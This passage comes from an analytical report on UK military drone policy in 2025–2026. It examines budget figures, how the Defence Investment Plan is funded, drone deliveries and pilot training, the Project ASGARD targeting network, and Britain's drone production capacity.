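The sums for drones are a small share of all defence spending. The £4 billion is 1.5% of the MOD's budgets for 2025-26 to 2028-29, which total about £270 billion. The DIP's £5 billion is 1.7% of £297.7 billion.

Neither percentage can be compared with Walker's 50/50 split between crewed and uncrewed equipment, because his split covers only the Army's capital spending. The defence total also covers salaries, housing, the other two services and £63.6 billion of nuclear work. Walker also counts one-way weapons in the uncrewed half, and the MOD pays for some of those from a separate £11.1 billion munitions budget.

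The DIP's spending on land equipment allows a fairer comparison of crewed and uncrewed programmes. It includes £7.9 billion for six crewed programmes: Challenger 3 tanks, Ajax and Boxer armoured vehicles, and Apache, Chinook and new medium helicopters. The Army's four main uncrewed programmes get £1.2 billion, counting all £450 million for surveillance drones rather than just the £310 million of new money. The Army will therefore spend more than six times as much on the crewed programmes. Adding munitions to the uncrewed total would narrow the gap, but the Army would need about 60% of the munitions budget for all three services to close it.

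The Army is therefore very unlikely to reach an even split by 2030 on this budget, and the DIP does not commit it to one. Its chapter on land forces describes the survivable, attritable and consumable layers in nearly the same words as Walker, but leaves out the 20-40-40 mix.

The MOD plans to invest at least £36 billion in new land capabilities between 2030 and 2035, or £7.2 billion a year, compared with £4.8 billion a year under the current plan. It has left much of its later spending unallocated so that it can buy technology that nobody has invented yet. That is a sensible way to buy drones, but it means that most of the shift Walker wants depends on money that future governments have yet to provide.

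### Where the £15 billion comes from

When the government published the DIP, it had identified £10.3 billion of the extra £15 billion for it and left the other £4.7 billion to be found in the autumn Budget, according to Jones (2026) in *Budget to set path to 3 per cent defence spend by 2030*.

Some of the funding it had identified was not cash. An MOD official told Janes that £3.4 billion of the £15 billion was spending power the department gained by handing over certain risks, such as the cost of security guarantees for Ukraine. Other departments supplied most of the rest. Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets* (2026) reported that every department would give up at least 1% of its capital budget, with transport and energy giving more. Cashman and Rogaly (2026), in *Buying the Dip*, put these cuts at £6.8 billion over four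 years. Adding the £3.4 billion and the missing £4.7 billion gives £14.9 billion, which matches the £15 billion total apart from rounding.

In his Budget on 28 October, Healey said that "reprioritization" in other departments would cover the £4.7 billion gap (Defense News, *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'*, 2026). Other departments will therefore give up about £11.5 billion over four years to pay for the DIP, which Healey has funded in full although it is very close to the plan he resigned over.

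### Healey's Budget

The Budget's money for drones was almost certainly not new. Browning reported £5 billion for advanced uncrewed systems over the rest of the Parliament, £400 million for Army drones and £300 million for StormFighter, a programme to develop autonomous jets that fly alongside crewed ones. The DIP, published no more than four months earlier, had listed the same three sums for autonomy as a whole, expendable drones and weapons, and autonomous jets.

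The drone money is easy to confuse with a separate £5 billion in the same Budget. The state-owned National Wealth Fund and British Business Bank will provide up to that amount in loans or investment over four years to companies in defence and related industries. A drone manufacturer might borrow some of it to build a factory, but it would have to repay the loan, and the Army would get drones only if it ordered them.

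The Budget did contain something new on regulation. Healey promised to legislate for a "regulatory carve-out" so that companies can test drones safely and expand production quickly. A proposed Regulation for Growth Bill would let ministers adapt existing rules temporarily for supervised trials and make the changes permanent if the trials went well. A new MOD-led unit would look for simpler ways to test autonomous systems. The government has not yet said which rules it would change, but if the bill passes, it could help Healey's case for speed more than announcing the same £5 billion again.

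The government has a date for raising defence spending to 3%, the target Healey had resigned over, but no funded plan for reaching it. In late August, Healey said he would not commit to reaching 3% by 2030 and would wait for the 2027 spending review. Two days before the Budget, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister, said it would set out a path to 3% by 2030 and to 3.5%, the NATO commitment, by 2035. *Budget 2026* (Lyon, 2026) reported that Healey had avoided any concrete pledge on public defence spending on the day and had again said the details would come in the spending review.

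The cost explains his caution. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, estimates that reaching 3% would cost an extra £17.3 billion in 2029-30 alone, more than the DIP adds in four years. Healey's rule is that tax revenue must cover day-to-day spending, and HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) forecasts that he will meet it by £15 billion that year. If most of the £17.3 billion went on wages, training and fuel, he would have to raise taxes, cut other services or break the rule. He would have more room if it went on equipment, but that would still use up most of the £24 billion margin against his debt rule.

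Healey argued in his resignation letter that Britain needed to spend 3% by 2030. None of this disproves that, and he may still believe it. The letter blamed the Treasury's unwillingness, but his first Budget suggests that the public finances were a large part of the problem.

### Too little or too much?

Most of the pressure on Healey is to spend more. Koopman's *Healey to unveil billions in defence spending as Tories demand he resign* (2026) reported that, before the Budget, opposition politicians and military figures called for a clear path to 3% of GDP by 2030, and the Conservatives demanded his resignation. Reaching 3.5% by 2035 would be harder still. At the time of the 2025 Budget, the official forecaster put the extra cost at £32 billion, according to Forces News' *Budget*.

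Ukraine's drone use gives some idea of how long the Army's drone money would last in a war. The UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* estimates that Ukraine uses about 200,000 drones a month. The drones in the Ukrainian operation that Reynolds and Watling described cost about $2,500 each, or a little under £1,900. At that price, the £400 million allocated over four years for expendable drones and weapons would buy around 210,000 drones, or about a month's supply for Ukraine.

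In peacetime the Army needs enough drones to train every unit and enough steady orders to keep open factories that could expand quickly in a war. It does not need to buy a wartime stock now, since most of it would be obsolete before anyone flew it. The £400 million is a reasonable start on training and keeping factories open, but it would be far too little to fight a war without a rapid increase in production. The Army also has to buy more expensive weapons with it.

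A smaller group of critics thinks Britain is already spending too much. Action on Armed Violence, a charity that studies the harm weapons do to civilians, questioned spending billions on weapons and drones while the government neglects diplomacy and the protection of civilians (Overton (2026), in *UK 2026 Budget*). The objection is mainly to how the government divides its money between defence and other ways of preventing war, so making drones cheaper or more effective would not answer it.

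Healey calls defence an engine for growth, but Cashman and Rogaly argue that the DIP will lose Britain more jobs than it creates, because of the cuts to other departments. The MOD expects its spending to support nearly 60,000 more jobs by 2029-30 than in 2023-24. Both claims could be true, because the MOD's figure leaves out jobs lost elsewhere when the government cuts spending on roads or energy to pay for defence. If the country lost jobs overall, Healey could still defend the drone money on military grounds, but he would have to stop presenting it as a way to create jobs.

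## Has the Army received the drones?

The Army has received thousands of small drones since Healey's speech to RUSI in June 2025, probably about 10,000 by June 2026, which is more than he promised. But the MOD won't say how many are for attack and how many for surveillance, so nobody outside the ministry can check each promise separately. The larger uncrewed aircraft that will fly with Apache helicopters may not be ready until 2030.

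Healey made six promises about equipment and training in that speech. This is where they stood in early December 2026:

| Promise | Progress | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 strike drones, starting in summer 2025 | Due in August 2025; many probably came months late | How many arrived, and when |
| Over 1,000 surveillance drones | Some are probably among the 10,000 small drones | Any separate count |
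| A drone for every section, the Army's smallest infantry unit | Enough small drones for one each | Which units have them |
| Thousands of trained operators | Over 3,000 pilots by June 2025, on the Army's count | How many have trained since |
| Uncrewed aircraft to fly with Apaches | Up to 24 due by 2030 | How many the MOD has ordered |
| A Drone Centre | Open since June 2026 | How many drones it has helped into service |

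### Ten thousand small drones

The 3,000 strike drones were almost certainly on order before Healey announced them. Twelve days before his speech, Eagle (2025) told MPs in *Unmanned Air Systems* that the Army had bought 450 first-person-view drones and would receive another 3,000 that August. They seem to have come late. On 3 December, Pollard (2025) said in *Unmanned Air Systems* that the whole MOD had received over 1,500 uncrewed systems in the past year, about half the number due in August alone.

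Deliveries then rose quickly. Pollard gave a total of nearly 10,000 since July 2024 in *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026), a written answer of 19 February. In June, Walker said the Army had given soldiers 10,000 small drones in six months, according to UK Defence Journal's *British army fields 10000 drones in six months* (2026). The two totals overlap, so adding them would count many drones twice.

Some other official figures are confusing. On 15 December 2025, Al Carns told MPs that the government was buying up to 5,400 drones "in 2024 alone" and up to 8,000 in 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Uncrewed defence systems*. He may have meant 2025, which was then nearly over. In April 2026, Pollard reported over 8,000 deliveries in total in *Uncrewed Systems* (2026), fewer than he had reported in February. He was answering a question an MP had tabled in December, so officials may have used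 an old count.

In his April answer, Pollard also said that spending on drones, excluding those for Ukraine, was over £450 million, of which over £300 million went on research and development. That leaves roughly £150 million for buying them. Walker, however, said the Army had invested £300 million in reusable and consumable systems in six months. His figure may include contracts the MOD had signed but not yet paid for, or single-use weapons other than drones.

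Ministers could clear much of this up by publishing a breakdown. Carns (2026), in *Uncrewed Systems*, would not say what share of the 5,400 was for British forces, on the grounds that an enemy could piece together what Britain has. That makes sense for the location and exact model of each drone, but less sense for Healey's promises. He had already announced how many strike and surveillance drones the Army would get, so confirming that they had arrived would tell Russia very little.

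Ten thousand drones should be enough to give every section one. A section has about eight soldiers, so even if the Army had the 76,000 full-time soldiers Healey wanted and all of them served in sections, there would be only 9,500. But a strike drone can be used only once, and soldiers crash drones while learning to fly them, so the Army will have to keep buying replacements.

The Army is also forming specialist drone units. The 1st Battalion of the Royal Anglian Regiment will become one of the first "Near Surface" infantry battalions, according to the British Army's *Drones, data and the future of British infantry*. A squadron commander in the Queen's Royal Hussars, a tank regiment, told the British Army that he was converting his Challenger 2 squadron into the first "Find and Strike Squadron", which combines reconnaissance, drone and strike troops. Healey usually proposed adding drones to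 heavy equipment, but this squadron is replacing its tanks with drones, although the tanks may go to other units.

### How many soldiers can fly them?

A few hours before Healey's speech, Walker told the same conference that the Army had trained over 3,000 drone pilots and would train another 6,000 over the next year. Published figures don't show whether it did. Halldale's *UK Army Reports 282 Personnel in Centralised sUAS Training* (February 2026) reported that 282 soldiers were on central courses for small drones. The Army planned to expand these to 915 places and to offer about 2,000 more within units. Together, those places would train fewer than half of Walker's 6,000 unless more than one soldier used each place in a year.

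According to *Over 120 British Army units now training with drones* (West, 2026), the MOD knew that 127 units were training with drones in March 2026. The MOD admitted that it had no central record of how many soldiers were training within their units. The number of units is good evidence that training has spread widely, but it doesn't show how many competent pilots each unit has.

The word "pilot" also covers different levels of skill. The British Army's *Soldiers advance from flying to fighting with drones* describes soldiers learning for the first time, in July 2025, to maintain first-person-view drones and fly them on one-way attacks. So most of the 3,000 pilots Walker had counted a month earlier had probably learned to fly a drone but not to attack with one.

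### The argument over three drones

On 3 November 2025, James Cartlidge told the Commons that the government had ordered only three drones for the British armed forces in its first financial year. He wanted ministers to abandon their deal over the Chagos Islands and spend the money on drones. Carns, replying for the government, did not dispute the figure. He listed Labour's trade deals and pointed out that the Conservatives had begun the Chagos negotiations, according to Westminster Brief.

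Carns had given a more useful answer a few minutes earlier, when he said that Britain had bought 10,000 drones in 2024 and was now sending up to 100,000 to Ukraine, while buying thousands more for its own forces. He also said that he had left the military because it was not learning the lessons of Ukraine, particularly about uncrewed systems.

Cartlidge's figure came from Eagle's *Unmanned Air Systems* answer of March 2025, which listed an urgent order for three surveillance aircraft. The figure was a poor guide to what the Army had by November, because by June the Army had 450 first-person-view drones. It must have bought them before Labour took office or after Eagle's answer, unless she left them out. Three surveillance aircraft may also cost more than hundreds of small drones, so the number of machines is a weak measure of the size of the effort.

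His underlying complaint had better evidence behind it. According to Pollard's February answer, spending on drones for Ukraine was £600 million in that financial year, four times the roughly £150 million the MOD had spent buying drones for British forces since July 2024. Britain delivered more than 85,000 drones to Ukraine between April and October 2025.

Britain had good reason to put Ukraine first, since Ukraine was at war and would use the drones before they became obsolete. But the scale of the deliveries shows that the MOD could buy drones in bulk when ministers made it a priority. British factories may not be able to supply the Army at the same rate, though, because some of the drones Britain pays for are made in Ukraine. In *Defence Secretary’s Dan Jarvis MBE MP speech*, Jarvis said in June 2026 that Britain had funded 150,000 of these.

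### How Project ASGARD works

Project ASGARD, the Army's network linking sensors to weapons, is meant to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. For example, a drone spots a column of vehicles and sends the column's position to a headquarters. AI software helps staff there sort that report from others and match the target with a weapon that can reach it. A commander decides whether to attack, and the network passes the order to the weapon's crew.

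Walker said that in a separate exercise, Project Convergence, a corps headquarters used three pieces of software to cut the time needed to attack a target from 16 minutes to four. The time saved matters because targets move. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers 8 km in 16 minutes but only 2 km in four.

The Army decided to go ahead with ASGARD in August 2024 and had companies under contract by January 2025. Fiorenza reported in *British Army identifies land forces imperatives* that the Army tested parts of the system on Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in May 2025. Nine months from decision to trial is a good example of the speed Healey wants.

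The results are less certain. Walker said ASGARD had made the Army's 4 Brigade able to act "10 times faster and 10 times further" than the year before. This was the Army's assessment of its own project, and Walker did not say who had measured the improvement, how, or against what.

The claim of a tenfold increase in distance is the easier one to interpret. Walker said the force in Estonia now had one-way drones that could hit targets over 250 km away. A tenfold increase would imply a starting point of 25 km, about the range of an ordinary artillery gun. The Army's rocket launchers could already reach 80 km, about a third as far as the new drones. On this reading, the tenfold gain comes from giving the brigade a longer-range weapon, not from the AI or the network.

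The other speed gains in Walker's speech were much smaller than tenfold. The corps headquarters became four times as fast, and a new training system cut the time from sensor to weapon by 33%, making soldiers about 1.5 times as fast. Neither figure is for ASGARD in Estonia, so neither disproves his claim, but tenfold looks more like a best case than an average. Walker said the Army had proved the idea only "to a point", with an early version.

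A later trial has a similar problem. Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya* reported that British soldiers had used a surveillance system and attack drones for 18 days without direct support from Helsing, the developer. The report relied on a Helsing employee who had worked alongside the soldiers. Eighteen days of repeated missions is a better test than a short demonstration, but the Army still needs someone other than the supplier to judge the results.

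Lessons from ASGARD will feed into the digital targeting web. A year after the SDR, Barrons told Forces News that the MOD believed it was about halfway to the first stage. The reviewers wanted the web within two years, so the first stage may be on schedule, but a complete network could take much longer.

### Larger drones, and trouble with Ajax

The aircraft that will fly with Apaches belong to Project NYX. The UK Government expects up to 24 to be operational by 2030, when they will scout, strike targets and carry out electronic warfare. Healey called the idea a "game-changer" in 2025, but the Army will have waited up to five years for it. A slower timetable is reasonable for an armed aircraft that must fly safely beside a crewed helicopter, but the first aircraft may contain technology that is already several years old.

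The MOD has made more progress with surveillance aircraft. Roughly two years after Healey announced that Watchkeeper would go, the MOD chose the AR5, a drone that Ukraine has used in combat, to replace it. In the government announcement *Fleet of spy drones to equip British soldiers and back jobs*, Wes Streeting, the current Defence Secretary, calls the drone's maker, Tekever, "UK-based". Tekever is a Portuguese company that will build the drone in Swindon.

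Crewed vehicles can also be late. In June 2025, Walker listed among the Army's successes the 121 Ajax armoured vehicles it had fielded that year. Seven months later, Healey told the Defence Committee that the MOD had withdrawn Ajax's initial operating capability, the formal declaration that the first units could use it on operations. The MOD took the programme away from the Army and put a new official in charge. The DIP still funds it.

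The Army had more than 100 Ajax vehicles and still could not rely on them, so 10,000 drones in soldiers' hands may not all be ready for war. Ajax's unreliability could also affect the 20-40-40 mix directly, because the reviewers wanted crewed platforms to control the reusable ones. Soldiers can fly small drones on foot, but larger ones may depend on vehicles such as Ajax.

### Is Britain building enough of them?

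The government's most visible evidence of progress is the Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon, the Drone Centre Healey had promised. Jarvis opened it on 12 June 2026, the day after Healey resigned. It opened about four months after the SDR's February deadline, which Carns (2025) had acknowledged in *Uncrewed Systems*. In *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*, the MOD said the site covers 545,000 square feet and will get new technology to the forces in weeks. It also said UK Defence Innovation had put over £142 million into expanding production of drones and anti-drone weapons in the past year.

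The DIP added an Uncrewed Systems Taskforce to develop and field new designs with industry, but the government announced no delivery targets for it. RAPSTONE, an Army scheme for getting new equipment to soldiers quickly, is a more practical sign of progress. Pollard (2026), in *Army*, listed short- and medium-range drones, counter-drone equipment, loitering munitions and ground vehicles among the equipment RAPSTONE was providing. The DIP gives the scheme another £50 million over 12 months for first-person-view and interceptor drones.

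The Army has much further to go with uncrewed ground vehicles. Britain is only now starting a programme to develop and produce its own. Forces News (2026) reported that Ukraine recorded over 9,000 missions by such vehicles in March 2026 alone, mostly to fight or carry supplies.

Several people who know the system well think Britain is moving too slowly. Barrons thought the Army needed perhaps £500 million more a year to carry out its plans faster. In November 2026 Carns, by then a former minister, warned that Britain was falling dangerously behind in drone production (PoliticsHome, *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns*, 2026). He knows the programme from the inside, although he shares responsibility for its pace. A day later, Martin asked in The House magazine why Britain was not producing more drones and whether infighting at the MOD was to blame (*Drones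 Have Changed The Face Of Warfare*, 2026).

A shortage of large orders is a simpler explanation. Pollard counted 19 contracts for remotely piloted aircraft between July 2024 and December 2025. A RUSI expert said in the think tank's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026) that large drone contracts were still not coming through, which was making it harder for companies to expand. UK Defence Journal's *UK must be able to make millions of drones says Pollard* reported that Pollard would rather have factories capable of making millions of drones than a large stockpile. But he acknowledged shortages of the motors, magnets and cameras those factories would need.

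Companies also complain about the rules for testing. Michael Martins, who runs the new trade body Autonomous UK, said that they cannot routinely fly drones beyond 2 km of line of sight, "barely 4%" of the kill zone in Ukraine, according to Forces News' *UK falling behind in drone tech and more investment is needed*. His members would profit from looser rules and larger orders, but the restriction is a real obstacle. By his figures, the kill zone is about 50 km deep, and a company that can test over only 2 km will struggle to show that its drone would work there. The law Healey promised in his Budget could remove the restriction without increasing the defence budget.
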